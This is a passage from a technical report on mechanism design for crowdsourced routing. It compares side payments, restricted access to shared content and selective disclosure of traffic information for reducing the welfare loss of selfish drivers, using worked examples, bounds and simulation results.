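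Users can also stay in the scheme even though it leaves them worse off. Suppose half of all users are needed for each path, and the first group values the content at 20% of the average. Its members have a payoff of 2 without payments. At the optimum, the pool is worth 4 to them and their burden is 3, so their payoff falls to 1. They stay because they would get nothing if they left. Tolls on parallel roads leave no user worse off if the revenue is refunded equally and total travel time falls.

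Participation is a smaller problem when valuations vary gradually. Li and colleagues also consider valuations spread evenly from zero to a maximum. Some users always leave if the burden is positive, and the planner chooses how many. With the same two paths and average valuation, if a quarter of users are enough to collect a path's content, about 4% leave and the scheme reaches 99.8% of optimal welfare. If half are needed, about 7% leave and it reaches 93%.

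### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues also simulated two equal groups on two paths. They used their formula for overlapping reports, fixed the average valuation at 0.5, and varied the travel cost and the first group's valuation. With side payments, welfare was at least 70% of the optimum in every case and reached the optimum when the groups were similar. The loss was largest when the first group's valuation was low and the travel cost was fairly low but not zero. There was no loss when the travel cost was so high that even the planner would not use the higher-cost path.

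These results suggest that the worst case is unusual, but it is hard to tell from them how much payments help. The loss without payments depends heavily on the number of users, items and reports per user, and the paper does not state what numbers the simulations assumed.

### Mixed groups on many paths

Li and colleagues left open how side payments perform when users with different valuations have three or more paths. An example shows that a guarantee of 1/2 cannot hold for every number of paths K. Let path 1 be free and each of the other K − 1 paths cost 2K. A fraction 1/K of the users can collect all of a path's content, and a smaller fraction collects proportionally less. Half the users value a path's content at 1 and the other half at 4.

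1. The optimum divides the users equally among the paths. The pool is worth 2.5K on average, and the average travel cost is 2(K − 1), so welfare is K/2 + 2.
2. With three or more paths, the first group will not accept this. The pool is worth K to its members, but their burden would be 2(K − 1).
3. To keep both groups, the planner can send at most 1/K of the users along the costlier paths. They collect one more path's content, which makes the pool worth 5 on average at an average travel cost of 2. Welfare is 3.
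4. If only the second group takes part, another path's content is worth 2 in total and costs 2 to collect. Welfare is no more than 2.

The ratio is therefore at most 3/(K/2 + 2) = 6/(K + 4), which is 0.86 for three paths, 0.43 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. Keeping only some of the first group gives less than 3, so it doesn't help. The second group values the full pool at 4K and could afford to pay for all the detours, but the planner can't charge its members more than others on the same path. Side payments remove the loss for any number of paths when valuations are equal, but the loss can grow with K again when they are mixed. Restricting access to part of the content can reduce the payments needed, and the next section covers a scheme that combines restricted access with side payments.

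Li and Duan later proposed side payments for any number of paths and several groups of users, who differ in which paths' content they value. They avoid the participation problem by assuming that the platform offers enough to make everyone travel. They state that their scheme secures at least half of optimal welfare, but it can secure less in the example with travel costs of 0, 3 and 6. The scheme charges users of path 1 a fixed 3, charges users of path 2 nothing, and gives the proceeds to users of path 3. If everyone is on path 2, nobody gains by switching, because paths 1 and 2 both have a burden of 3 and path 3 has a burden of 6 when there are no proceeds to share. Welfare is then 7, while the optimum is 27, and the ratio tends to 1/3 as travel costs shrink.

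The error in the proof is an inequality in the wrong direction. It assumes that users who spread over several paths collect no more in total than they would if they all took one. They collect more, because content accumulates ever more slowly on a path.

Li and Duan's scheme reached between about 60% and just over 80% of an upper limit on optimal welfare in tests on the six Los Angeles routes, with six randomly generated groups of users. This is weak evidence that the payments help, because selfish users who valued all six routes equally would reach 68% to 83% of the optimum without payments.

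### Users who arrive one at a time

The schemes so far collect and pay out money at the same moment. If users arrive one by one, the platform needs to collect money before it can reward anyone. *When Mobile Crowdsourcing Meets Queueing Systems* (Li, Duan and Shroff, 2026) studies customers who choose between a reliable service and one or more queues. Each customer who visits a queue reports its length to a shared app. Selfish customers visit a queue too rarely at some times and too often at others, and the resulting loss has no upper limit.

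In each cycle, the mechanism charges some customers before it rewards others, so the platform's balance never falls below zero. It keeps the ratio of optimal to actual welfare below 2, so customers get more than half of the optimal welfare. If time is continuous and service times are exponential, the bound on the ratio rises to 5.

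## Restricting shared information on the cheaper paths

Side payments need a billing system and can drive away users who care little about the content. Li and colleagues also propose a mechanism without money, in which a user of path k sees only a fraction a_k of the pool, except that users of the costliest path see all of it. An app could do this by hiding some reports or offering poorer service. Li and Duan point to Yelp, Google Maps and Waze, which already give better service or wider editing rights to people who contribute more.

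The budget balances because nobody pays. Users also have reason to participate, since anyone can take the free path and still see part of the pool. The fraction of the pool a user sees depends only on the path they take, so users have nothing to misreport.

### Choosing the fractions

Let Q be the value of the full pool to each user, and let the three paths cost 0, c_2 and c_3. The payoffs are then

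path 1: a_1·Q

path 2: a_2·Q − c_2

path 3: Q − c_3

and they are equal when

a_1 = 1 − c_3/Q and a_2 = 1 − (c_3 − c_2)/Q

In the example with travel costs of 0, 3 and 6, an equal split gives a pool worth 30, so the fractions are 0.8 for path 1 and 0.9 for path 2. Users of path 1 miss content worth 6. Users of path 2 miss content worth 3 and have a travel cost of 3, and users of path 3 have a travel cost of 6. Everyone's payoff is 24, compared with 10 without the mechanism.

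Every user therefore bears the full cost of the costliest path in use, either as travel or as missing content. With side payments, each user bears only the average travel cost, which is 3 here, because what one user pays another receives. Withheld content goes to nobody, so its average value, (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3 in the example, is lost. This loss is the gap between the welfare of 24 and the optimum of 27.

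The value withheld on path 1 has to equal c_3 however large the pool is, so a larger pool needs a smaller percentage cut. In Li and colleagues' model of repeated trips, the planner can show users of the free path a larger fraction of the pool when information stays useful for longer, but the value lost stays the same.

### A worse equilibrium with the same fractions

With fractions of 0.8 and 0.9, everyone taking path 1 is also an equilibrium. The pool is then worth only 10, and the payoffs are 8 on path 1, 6 on path 2 and 4 on path 3, so nobody gains by switching. Welfare is 8, which is lower than without the mechanism. Users are already on path 1 before the mechanism starts, so announcing these fractions alone would take a fifth of the content away from everyone without changing which path they take.

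No other choice of fixed fractions avoids the problem if all users value the content equally. The pool is worth 10 whenever everyone is on one path. If everyone takes the path with the highest a_k·10 − c_k, nobody can gain by leaving, and welfare is at most 10. Li and colleagues use a similar argument for two paths, and conclude that a planner who judges the mechanism by its worst equilibrium should withhold nothing. Their more favourable welfare figures assume that users reach the better equilibrium.

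A planner who can watch the traffic might move users to the desired split in stages. If users of path 1 see less than 70% of the shared information and users of path 2 see all of it, path 2 is more attractive than path 1 even when it is empty. Once a third of users have moved to path 2, the planner can change the fraction shown on each path to draw others from path 1 to path 3.

Congestion can also remove the bad equilibrium. On Pigou's two roads with shared content, welfare is zero without a mechanism. If users of the narrow road see only three quarters of that content, the unique equilibrium is an equal split, with welfare of 1 compared with an optimum of 5/4. When everyone takes the narrow road, the delay and the missing content together give them a reason to switch.

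### Keeping users close to an equal split

Even if users start at an equal split, fractions of exactly 0.8 and 0.9 may not keep them there. If a few users drift from path 3 to path 1, the pool shrinks, so the extra access on path 3 is worth slightly less than 6 and more users leave path 3. This shrinks the pool further, and the cycle continues until everyone is on path 1.

Li and colleagues avoid this by aiming for a pool slightly below its maximum. With a target of 29.7 instead of 30, the fractions are about 0.798 and 0.899. Payoffs are equal at any flow that yields a pool worth 29.7, so there are infinitely many equilibria, all with welfare of 23.7. The stable set consists of the equilibria in which path 3 carries more traffic than path 1. One such flow is 0.323, 0.333 and 0.343.

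To prove stability, they assume that users leave the path with the lowest payoff for the one with the highest, and they track the squared gap between the pool's value and its target:

1. If the pool is above the target, path 3 has the highest payoff and path 1 the lowest, so users move from path 1 to path 3. Path 3 is already the busier of the two, so the move makes the flow less even and the pool shrinks towards the target.
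2. If the pool is below the target, the ranking reverses. Users move from path 3 to path 1, the flow becomes more even, and the pool grows towards the target.

The squared gap therefore keeps falling until users reach the stable set. A quantity used in this way is a Lyapunov function.

The argument has a gap, because path 2 always ranks in the middle and its traffic never changes. If its share is too far from a third, no division of the remaining users can raise the pool to the target. For instance, the pool can reach only 29.5 from a flow of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. Users then keep leaving path 3, even after paths 1 and 3 are equal, until they are all on path 1. With a target of 29.7, the share on path 2 must be within about 0.01 of a third. Lowering the target to 27 widens this margin to 0.1 but reduces welfare to 21.

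### Using three paths, two or one

If users do reach the better equilibrium, welfare equals the value of the pool minus the cost of the costliest path in use. Let v(x) again be the value of what a share x of the users collects on one path. The planner then compares three figures:

- one path: v(1)
- two paths: 2v(1/2) − c_2
- three paths: 3v(1/3) − c_3

Li and colleagues assume evenly spaced costs, so c_2 is half of c_3. Using all three paths is best if c_3 is at most 2[3v(1/3) − 2v(1/2)]. Above that, using two paths is best until c_3 reaches 2[2v(1/2) − v(1)]. Beyond this second threshold, the planner should withhold nothing and leave everyone on path 1. To use two paths, the planner sets a_1 just below 1 − c_2/(2v(1/2)) and gives users of path 2 full access. Nobody then takes path 3, which costs more and offers no more content.

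Suppose that in the earlier case, where 300 users each report one of 300 items, each item is worth 1 to every user. The planner should then use three paths if path 3 costs up to 69, two if it costs more than 69 and up to 121, and one if it costs more than 121. At a cost of 121, 17% of users still take path 3 in the unrestricted optimum, and welfare is 141. Restriction achieves only 95, the same as doing nothing, because even users who stay on the free path must lose as much as the detour costs.

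In the main example, a third of the users can collect everything on a path, and both thresholds are at a cost of 20. The table shows how welfare changes with the cost of the detours.

| Costs of the three paths | Fractions on paths 1 and 2 | No mechanism | Restriction, better equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.93, 0.97 | 10 | 28 | 29 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.8, 0.9 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
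| 0, 6, 12 | 0.6, 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| 0, 9, 18 | 0.4, 0.7 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| 0, 12, 24 | 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Restriction works best when detours are cheap, which is when selfish choice wastes the largest share of the optimum.

The price of anarchy nevertheless remains 1/3, even if users always reach the better equilibrium. Suppose the paths cost 0, 10 and 20, and a handful of users can collect everything on a path. A planner would send a handful along each of the costlier paths, for a welfare of almost 30, since hardly anyone bears the cost. Under restriction, welfare is 10 with one path, two paths (20 − 10) or three (30 − 20). If each further path costs another 10, the same reasoning gives 1/K for K paths.

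### Why differences between users can help

Restriction affects users more if they value the content more. For example, the last section's two groups value the content at 5% and 195% of the average. If the paths cost 0 and 6, each holds content worth 10 to the average user, and it takes half of all users to collect a path's content, side payments reach a welfare of only 11.4.

Suppose users of the free path see just under 69% of the pool. At an equal split, the full pool is worth 39 to the second group and 1 to the first. The missing 31% is worth about 12 to the second group, more than the travel cost of 6, so this group takes the costlier path. It is worth only 0.3 to the first group, which stays on the free path. Only the first group loses content, which it barely values, and welfare is 16.8, close to the optimum of 17.

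The bad equilibrium also disappears. If everyone were on the free path, the pool would be worth 19.5 to the second group and the missing 31% of it would be worth slightly more than 6, so they would move even if nobody else did.

| First group's valuation, as a share of the average | Side payments | Restriction | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all users alike) | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| 20% | 17 | 16.3 | 17 |
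| 10% | 13.5 | 16.7 | 17 |
| 5% | 11.4 | 16.8 | 17 |

This works only if the second group values the content enough more than the first. In the example, it must value the content more than twice as much, because the pool doubles in value between the old equilibrium and an equal split. With a smaller difference, any restriction strong enough to move the second group off the free path would also move the first group once the pool had grown.

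Restriction also has a worst case of 1/2 for two groups on two paths. Suppose the costlier path costs 20, a handful of users can collect everything on it, and the first group values the content at almost nothing. The optimal welfare is nearly 20. Restriction cannot send only a handful of users to the costlier path, because everyone in the second group responds alike. If half of all users take that path, the average travel cost is 10 and welfare is about 10, the same as without a mechanism. Side payments would work well here if the first group valued the content enough to cover its share of a few trips.

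Restriction loses this advantage when valuations vary gradually. With the evenly spread valuations from the last section, restriction reaches 91% of the optimum and side payments reach 93% if half of all users are needed to collect a path's content. If a quarter are enough, restriction reaches 88% and side payments reach 99.8%.

### What the simulations found

In Li and colleagues' simulations of two groups on two paths, restriction reached at least 60% of optimal welfare in every case, compared with at least 70% for side payments. Side payments did better in most cases, and restriction did better only when the first group valued the content very little and the travel cost was small. At a travel cost of 20, restriction did better if the first group valued the content at less than about 8% of the average.

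As in the examples above, payments work better when users are similar, and restriction works better when many users barely want the content and the detour adds little burden. The 60% is not guaranteed, because the simulated welfare under restriction assumes that similar users reach the better equilibrium.

### Fractions that follow the traffic

Li and Duan let the fractions change with the flow. On two paths, if a share x of users takes the costlier path, those users see a fraction 1 − x of the pool, and users of the free path see a fraction x. If everyone takes the free path, they therefore see none of the pool. If travel costs are small and the content on the free path is worth more than the detour, the only equilibrium is close to an equal split.

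At an equal split, however, every user sees only half the pool. If the content on both paths is equally valuable, half of a pool from two paths is worth no more than everything on one path, so this rule cannot improve on the selfish outcome. It is a useful safeguard if users care much more about the costlier path, since selfish users would then collect little that anyone wants.

Li and Duan's formulas do not support their statement that an extended version secures a quarter of the optimum for any number of paths. With K paths and negligible travel costs, each user sees only 1/K of the pool at equilibrium. For three equally valuable paths, the rule makes two thirds of users take one path and a sixth take each of the others. In the main example, with travel costs close to zero, the pool is worth 20 and each user sees a third of it, so welfare is 6.7, which is 2/9 of the optimum.

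In tests on the six Los Angeles routes, this mechanism reached 29% to 44% of the upper limit on optimal welfare, about half what Li and Duan's side payments reached. Even 29% is surprisingly high for a rule under which each user would see only about a sixth of the pool if travel were almost free.

### Combining restriction with payments

Li and colleagues also combine the two mechanisms on two paths. Users of the free path see only a fraction a of the pool and pay a charge, which goes to users of the costlier path. The restriction already gives users a reason to take the costlier path, so the payment only has to cover the rest of the travel cost. A smaller payment makes the free-path users who fund it more likely to stay, and the payment lets the planner withhold less content.

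Let θ be the second group's valuation of the content, Q the amount in the pool, c the cost of the detour and x the share of users who take it. The second group is indifferent between the paths when

charge = x·[c − (1 − a)·θQ]

The term (1 − a)·θQ is how much that group values the withheld content. If it exceeds c, the charge is negative, so users of the free path receive money.

For the two groups with valuations of 5% and 195%, achieving an equal split with payments alone takes a charge of 3, which is more than the first group will accept. With restriction alone, the planner has to withhold 31% of the pool. If the planner combines the two, a charge of 0.89 and sharing a fraction of 0.89 of the pool are enough. The first group's payoff is then zero, so it is only just willing to stay, and welfare is 16.95, compared with the optimum of 17.

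The charge also depends on traffic. It becomes prohibitive if too few users take the costlier path and turns into a large reward for users of the free path if too many do. This rules out the equilibrium in which everyone takes the free path. In the example, a fraction of 0.85 needs no payment at the target, and the charge matters only if users deviate from that target.

For two equal groups on two paths, Li and colleagues prove that the combined mechanism always secures at least 0.7 of the optimum, whereas each mechanism alone guarantees only 1/2. Their proof considers four simple options:

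- leave users alone
- split them equally by restricting content
- use payments that keep both groups
- use payments and let the first group leave

Each option does badly only for some travel costs, and no travel cost makes all four fall to 0.7 of the optimum or below.

The guarantee cannot exceed 0.75. Suppose the first group places no value on the content and the detour costs 60. Suppose also that a handful of users on a path collect a third of the content that all users would collect there, and that content grows linearly with traffic beyond that point. If a path's content is worth 10 to the average user when everyone takes it, the optimum is about 13.3, because a handful of users on the costlier path add 3.3. Any positive charge drives the first group away, and the detour costs too much for restriction to help. Welfare is therefore 10, about 0.75 of the optimum, whether the planner leaves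 users alone or runs the scheme for the second group only.

The bound of 0.7 does not extend to many paths. In the last section's example with K paths, side payments achieve a welfare of at most 3, and adding restriction does not raise that limit, whatever fractions and payments the planner sets on each path. In that example, exploring another path costs an average of 2 per user. The second group's benefit, averaged over all users, is also 2, just covering the cost. To make the second group pay that much, the planner has to withhold enough content from the first group's cheaper deal that the second group won't choose it, so the first group gains nothing from the extra path.

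*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a similar constraint when several parties pool data to train a shared model. Its mechanism gives high-cost parties a less accurate model so that low-cost parties do not choose the smaller contribution meant for high-cost parties.

In the K-path example, the combined mechanism thus has the same upper limit as side payments alone, 6/(K + 4), which is below 0.7 for five or more paths.

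## Hiding or selecting traffic information

A planner can change the flow without charging anyone by choosing which traffic information to reveal, because that information affects what users believe about the paths. Unlike restricting shared content, which makes the content less valuable to users, withholding traffic information does no harm in itself, because total travel time depends only on which paths users take.

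Hiding all traffic information can make trips much longer. Suppose an accident blocks one of two roads each day, at random. The clear road takes 1 unit of time and the blocked road takes 99. Users who don't know which road is blocked choose it half the time, so their average trip takes 50 units. Users who know which road is clear need only 1. But revealing everything is not always best, and the effect depends on the kind of information.

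### Knowing how delay responds to traffic

In a Wardrop equilibrium, users compare only the current delays on the paths. *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2020) examines what changes if the users of a computer network also know how each link's delay depends on its load and how much traffic other users send. In the paper's model, each user is large enough to affect delays and can split traffic across paths.

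Suppose one path has a delay of x + 1/2, where x is the traffic on it, and another has a constant delay of 2. Other users already send 1 unit along each, and one more user has 1 unit to send. If this user splits it equally, both paths have a delay of 2, and a user who sees only the delays has no reason to change the split. A user who knows the delay formulas can work out that it is better to send only 1/4 unit along the first path. That path's delay then falls to 1.75, which reduces the user's total delay by 0.06 and the total delay of the others on that path by 0.25.

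On parallel links, the extra information therefore helps everyone. Scherrer and colleagues prove that this information never raises the price of anarchy for equal users who share one link with a cost of x^p and any number of links with a constant cost. Pigou's example with a few large users, from the start of the report, is one such case. The gain disappears as the users become negligibly small.

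Giving users less information can reduce total delay in some networks where they can make detours over each other's links. Suppose two pairs of computers each send one unit of traffic and have a direct link whose delay is x when it carries x units. Two connecting links, each with delay x/3, let each pair also use the other's direct link. Pairs that see only the delays stay on their own links, which is optimal. Pairs that know how delay depends on traffic divert some of their traffic to reduce the delay for the rest. Both end up diverting a quarter, which leaves the direct links as busy as before and raises the total delay by a twelfth.

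Scherrer and colleagues also simulated Abilene, an American research network with 11 nodes. Users who saw only delays came close to the optimum, and fully informed users lost less than 4%. Neither result supports hiding load information on parallel paths.

### Knowing which roads exist

Navigation apps also tell drivers about roads they did not know. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) divide users, each too small to affect traffic alone, into groups that know different roads. Each user takes the fastest route they know. The paradox occurs when learning of more roads makes a group's trips longer.

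This cannot happen on parallel paths. Suppose one group learns of new paths and some paths become slower as a result.

1. The slower paths must carry more traffic than before, so some group has moved traffic onto them from paths that did not become slower.
2. A group whose knowledge is unchanged would not do this. The paths it left were at least as fast before, and their advantage has grown.
3. The traffic must therefore come from the newly informed group. That group could still use a path it has left, which is no slower than before, so its trips take no longer.

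However, informing some users can hurt others. Suppose half the users in Pigou's example know only the wide road. The other half take the narrow road at a cost of 1/2, and the flow is optimal. If everyone learns of the narrow road, they all take it and its cost rises to 1. The newly informed users gain nothing, and the others' cost doubles.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that only one kind of network guarantees that new information won't leave the users who receive it worse off. Such a network consists of one or more sections joined end to end, and every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. Parallel paths meet this condition, but few real road networks do.

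### Public news of road conditions

Telling drivers about road conditions can lengthen the average trip even when everyone knows both roads. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) gives an example with a demand of 1. The first road takes 3/2 + x/2, where x is the traffic on that road. The second is equally likely to be in a good state, where it takes 8/5 + x/5 for its own traffic x, or in a bad state, where it takes 2 regardless of traffic. The table shows the total travel time.

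| State of the second road | Users know the state | Users know only the odds | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.714 | 1.778 | 1.711 |
| Bad | 2.000 | 1.889 | 1.875 |
| Average | 1.857 | 1.833 | 1.793 |

When users know that the second road is bad, they all take the first until its travel time also reaches 2, as in Pigou's example. When they know only the odds, a third of the traffic still takes the second road. This reduces congestion on the first road in the bad state, and that gain outweighs the loss in the good state.

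A planner can also reveal part of the truth through a public signal, a message that every user receives. The planner fixes a rule for which message to send in each state, and users who know the rule update their beliefs when they hear the message. In this example, revealing nothing is best if users always take the road with the lowest expected travel time.

Massicot and Langbort cite route-choice studies from 2004 and 2005 as evidence that drivers often fail to do so. They therefore consider drivers who accept any road whose expected time is within ε of the fastest, and a planner who prepares for the worst flow that could result. The best signal changes with ε:

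- **ε = 0:** Silence gives an average of 1.833, compared with 1.857 for full disclosure.
- **ε = 0.05:** Silence and full disclosure both give 1.863. The best rule announces the bad state in 57% of the cases where it occurs and otherwise says nothing, which gives 1.859.
- **ε = 0.1:** Full disclosure gives 1.871, compared with 1.900 for silence.

Withholding traffic information becomes less useful when drivers are tolerant, because they may stay on the first road even when they expect the second to be slightly faster. If drivers know that the second road is bad, they may all be on the first already, so tolerance cannot make that case worse.

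The best amount of disclosure does not always increase with drivers' tolerance. In another of their two-road examples, full disclosure is best only for tolerances between about 0.71 and 1.22. If drivers will accept any road, disclosing nothing is always best for a planner concerned with the worst-case flow, because without information that flow cannot adapt to the state of the roads.

On parallel roads, a tolerance of ε adds at most ε to the average trip time, whatever message drivers receive. A planner who designs signals for exact drivers therefore comes within ε of the best possible result. Overestimating the tolerance can also lengthen trips. In the first example, a planner who assumes a tolerance of 0.1 reveals everything, and exact drivers then average 1.857 instead of 1.833.

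### Why short-sighted users explore too little

The planner in these examples already knows the state of the roads. Navigation platforms learn it from drivers, so someone has to try a road before others can benefit from the information. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2022) models this with one user per period, who chooses between a safe path and N uncertain ones.

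Delay carries over from one period to the next, and each user adds a fixed amount Δ to the delay on their path. On the safe path, a constant fraction of the old delay remains. On an uncertain path, most of the old delay clears in good conditions, but it persists or grows in bad ones. Users cannot observe these conditions directly, but they report whether they met a hazard, such as ice or a jam, and the platform updates its estimate of the conditions.

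In one of Li and Duan's simulations, a user has an 80% chance of meeting a hazard in bad conditions and a 20% chance in good ones, and conditions have a 99% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. If the platform initially puts the chance of bad conditions at 50%, a hazard report raises its estimate for the next period to 79%, while a report of no hazard lowers it to 21%.

Current apps share all this information, and short-sighted users take the path with the lowest expected delay. They overuse an uncertain path when it looks good, because they ignore the congestion they leave for later users, and underuse it when it looks bad, because they ignore the value of their report.

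Too little exploration can cause an unlimited loss. Let ρ be the discount factor, so that a delay t periods ahead counts ρ^t as much as a delay now. Suppose the safe path has a steady delay of 100, and each user adds 1. An uncertain path also has an expected delay of 100. Its delay will almost certainly clear by the next period, but the expected delay stays at 100 because there is a tiny chance that the delay will multiply enormously.

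Short-sighted users never try the uncertain path, so their discounted total is 100/(1 − ρ). A planner sends the first user along it. The report almost certainly shows that the path is in good condition, and each later user then has a delay of only 1. The planner's total is about

100 + ρ/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the two totals are 2,000 and 119, a ratio of 16.8. As the delay each user adds becomes negligible, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − ρ), which is 20 for ρ = 0.95 and 100 for ρ = 0.99. The loss grows with ρ because one user's report benefits all later users, and a higher ρ gives them more weight.

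### Selective disclosure

Hiding everything also fails in this model. Without traffic information, users know only how the paths behave in the long run. If an uncertain path usually clears quickly, they take it even when it has an enormous jam that would clear by the next period. A planner would send one user along the safe path while the jam cleared. The ratio has no upper limit because the jam can be arbitrarily large.

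Li and Duan's remedy is selective disclosure. For each arriving user, the platform takes these steps:

1. It works out which path is best for long-run total delay.
2. It predicts which path the user would take with no news.
3. If the safe path is best but the user would take an uncertain one, it shows the latest expected delays on all paths.
4. In every other case, it hides the delays.
5. It always recommends the best path, but never shows its estimates of conditions, past reports or earlier users' choices.

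Step 3 warns users about jams. Step 4 means that users who receive advice to explore a path don't see that it looks slow. Li and Duan state that the price of anarchy is then at most

1/(1 − ρ/2)

In Li and Duan's worst case, users see the delays and still take the uncertain path because it is slightly faster than the safe one. Its delay stays at some level J, so the discounted total is J/(1 − ρ). A planner would send the first user along the safe path, with a delay of about J, to reduce the delay for later users. Li and Duan argue that this can at most halve the later delays, so the optimal total is at least J + ρJ/[2(1 − ρ)]. Dividing the first total by the second gives an upper bound of 2/(2 − ρ) on the price of anarchy, which is 1.90 for ρ = 0.95 and never exceeds 2.

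The halving argument is not always correct. If an uncertain path clears completely whenever one user skips it, the next user has no delay. The ratio is then 1/(1 − ρ + ρ²), which exceeds the stated bound if ρ is less than 1/2 but is never more than 4/3.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that users who cannot see the delays follow the recommendation. A user who would otherwise take the safe path may refuse advice to explore an uncertain one. The advice is credible if the platform usually recommends an uncertain path because earlier users found it clear, and only occasionally to get a new report. Users who cannot tell which reason applies then gain on average by following the advice.

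In simulations with two uncertain paths, full information produced a total more than 10 times the optimum, while selective disclosure kept it below twice the optimum. The loss from full information fell as the number of uncertain paths rose from two to five, because users had more alternatives to a bad path. The worst case of 1/(1 − ρ) can occur with only one uncertain path.

### Random arrivals

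Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, let a user arrive in each period with probability λ. The average gap between users is 1/λ periods, and ρ^(1/λ) replaces ρ in both formulas. With ρ = 0.95 and one user every two periods on average, the lower bound for full information falls from 20 to 10.3, and the bound for selective disclosure from 1.90 to 1.82. Reports are less valuable because the next user benefits from them later.

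They also tested selective disclosure on a two-stage journey across Shanghai, with two routes in each stage. They used recorded traffic to estimate how conditions changed, and simulated the drivers. Selective disclosure stayed within 20% of the optimal total, while full information exceeded it by more than 100% and hiding everything by more than 180%. The test shows how well the mechanism works on realistic roads if drivers respond as the model assumes, but provides no evidence that they would.

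### Hiding news from some users and advising others

*Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) models a random number of users arriving in each period. These users slow each other down immediately, and those on uncertain paths also affect later delays on those paths. The platform combines their reports by majority vote, so its information about a path is more accurate when more users take that path.

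With full information, the price of anarchy is at least 2. In the worst case, the uncertain paths look just slow enough for everyone to take the safe path. A planner sends a few users to find an uncertain path in good condition, and later users move to it. Its travel time gradually rises back to that of the safe path, but until then users' average travel time is only about half as long.

Hiding all traffic information can again cause an unlimited loss. Suppose ten users choose between a safe path, whose delay is 20 plus the number of users on it, and an uncertain path, whose delay is usually 5 plus the number of users on it. Without traffic information, all ten take the uncertain path, expecting a delay of 15. If the 5 turns out to be 500, their total delay is 5,100, compared with 300 if they had all taken the safe path.

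Li and Duan also consider a platform that tells each user which path to take, according to a fixed rule based on current conditions. They argue that the loss is again unbounded, because a user who is recommended a path learns only that the platform is sending at least one user there. When there are many users, this is little information about conditions, so users choose as if they had none. But a fully rational user would learn more, because a user is more likely to receive that recommendation when the platform is sending many people along the path.

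Li and Duan's own mechanism divides the users in each period at random into two groups:

1. The first group receives no news and splits over the paths as uninformed users would.
2. Each user in the second group receives a private recommendation drawn at random. The platform uses one probability of recommending an uncertain path if the path looks good and another if it looks bad.
3. The platform sets these probabilities so that a recommended path is more likely to be good than bad, which gives users a reason to follow the advice.
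4. It chooses the size of the first group to bring the numbers on each path as close as possible to the optimum.

Suppose a path looks good 60% of the time, and the platform recommends it to half of the second group when it looks good and to a fifth when it looks bad. A user who receives the recommendation can infer a 79% probability that the path looks good. The platform still gets reports when the path looks bad, because it sends a fifth of the group there.

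The platform can control traffic more finely by choosing how many users to hide the news from. Suppose there are 100 users, half of the uninformed users would take an uncertain path, and the platform recommends that path to a fifth of the others. If it hides the news from 33 users, about 30 of the 100 take the path.

Li and Duan prove that this mechanism keeps the price of anarchy below 5/4 and that no other mechanism based only on information can guarantee a lower value. The remaining loss occurs when the uncertain paths are so attractive that everyone takes them even in bad conditions. No one would then switch to the safe path whatever information they received, although a planner would send some users there to reduce congestion.

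The mechanism was tested on recorded traffic, again with simulated drivers, for three partly overlapping routes in Beijing from the Palace Museum to the National Stadium. It came within 5% of the optimal total, while full information exceeded the optimum by about 90% and hiding all information exceeded it by about 125%.

### Commuters who remember

Commuters make the same trip every day, so they may explore paths for their own future benefit. They also remember what they saw, which makes it harder to hide information from them. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) studies many small users who each minimise their own long-run cost. Each day they choose among one safe path and N uncertain ones, which alternate between a low and a high cost.

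Selfish users can stop exploring a path even when they consider future costs. If they find that a path has a high cost, and high-cost periods usually last a long time, nobody returns to check it, because anyone who did would bear the cost of the trip but share the benefit with everyone. A planner would keep sending a tiny fraction of users, which would add almost nothing to the total cost and reveal when the path had improved. The price of anarchy has no upper limit whether traffic information is fully shared or completely hidden.

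No mechanism based only on information can guarantee a ratio below

1 + 1/(4N + 3)

This equals the loss on N congested roads with travel time x beside one with travel time 1 + x, when demand is N. Users who have just found the uncertain paths in good condition keep using them, and nothing the platform tells them can make them account for the congestion they cause. Li and Duan propose a mechanism that reaches this limit by giving different random recommendations to users with different recent experience. It mainly targets users who did not take a path the day before and so know less about it.

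Both limits fall when there are more uncertain paths. The middle column gives the highest value for the two-group mechanism, which applies when there are very many users or when errors in their reports do almost no harm.

| Uncertain paths | Two groups, short-sighted users | Best possible, far-sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.091 |
| 5 | 1.083 | 1.043 |
| 10 | 1.045 | 1.023 |

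The figures in the last column are lower partly because the models differ. In the commuter model, today's traffic does not affect tomorrow's costs, so overusing a good path harms only the people travelling that day.

### Other sources, trust and fairness

Drivers can often find hidden news elsewhere. In their 2025 paper, Li and Duan suppose that a fraction φ of users rely on one platform and the others also have other sources. With one user per period, the price of anarchy under selective disclosure is then at most the larger of

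1/(1 − ρ/2) and 1/[1 − (1 − φ)ρ]

The first term is larger when at least half of users rely on the platform alone, so the remaining users don't weaken the guarantee. Below that share, the guarantee weakens quickly. With ρ = 0.95, the bound rises from 1.90 to 4.2 if a fifth of users rely on the platform alone, and to 6.9 if a tenth do.

Trust is harder to model. Recommendations work only if following them is worthwhile on average, which fails if the platform sends too many people onto slow roads. Random recommendations can meet this condition and still send some drivers onto roads that the platform expects to be slow. Drivers who later compare their trips could notice this and may stop following the advice, even if it has served them well on average.

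Exploration also burdens some users more than others. In the example with a delay of 100 on both paths, the first user loses nothing on average by trying the uncertain one, but in other cases the loss can be large. Li and Duan show that when the optimal choice differs from the selfish one, its expected delay can be up to 1/(1 − ρ) times that of the selfish choice. With ρ = 0.95, the maximum ratio is 20, so a planner could send someone on a 100-minute trip when a 5-minute one is available.

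Choosing explorers at random spreads this burden among frequent travelers, since each of them also benefits from other people's reports. It does little for someone who makes the trip only once. A platform could limit how much any one user sacrifices, but it would then learn less about the roads that look worst.
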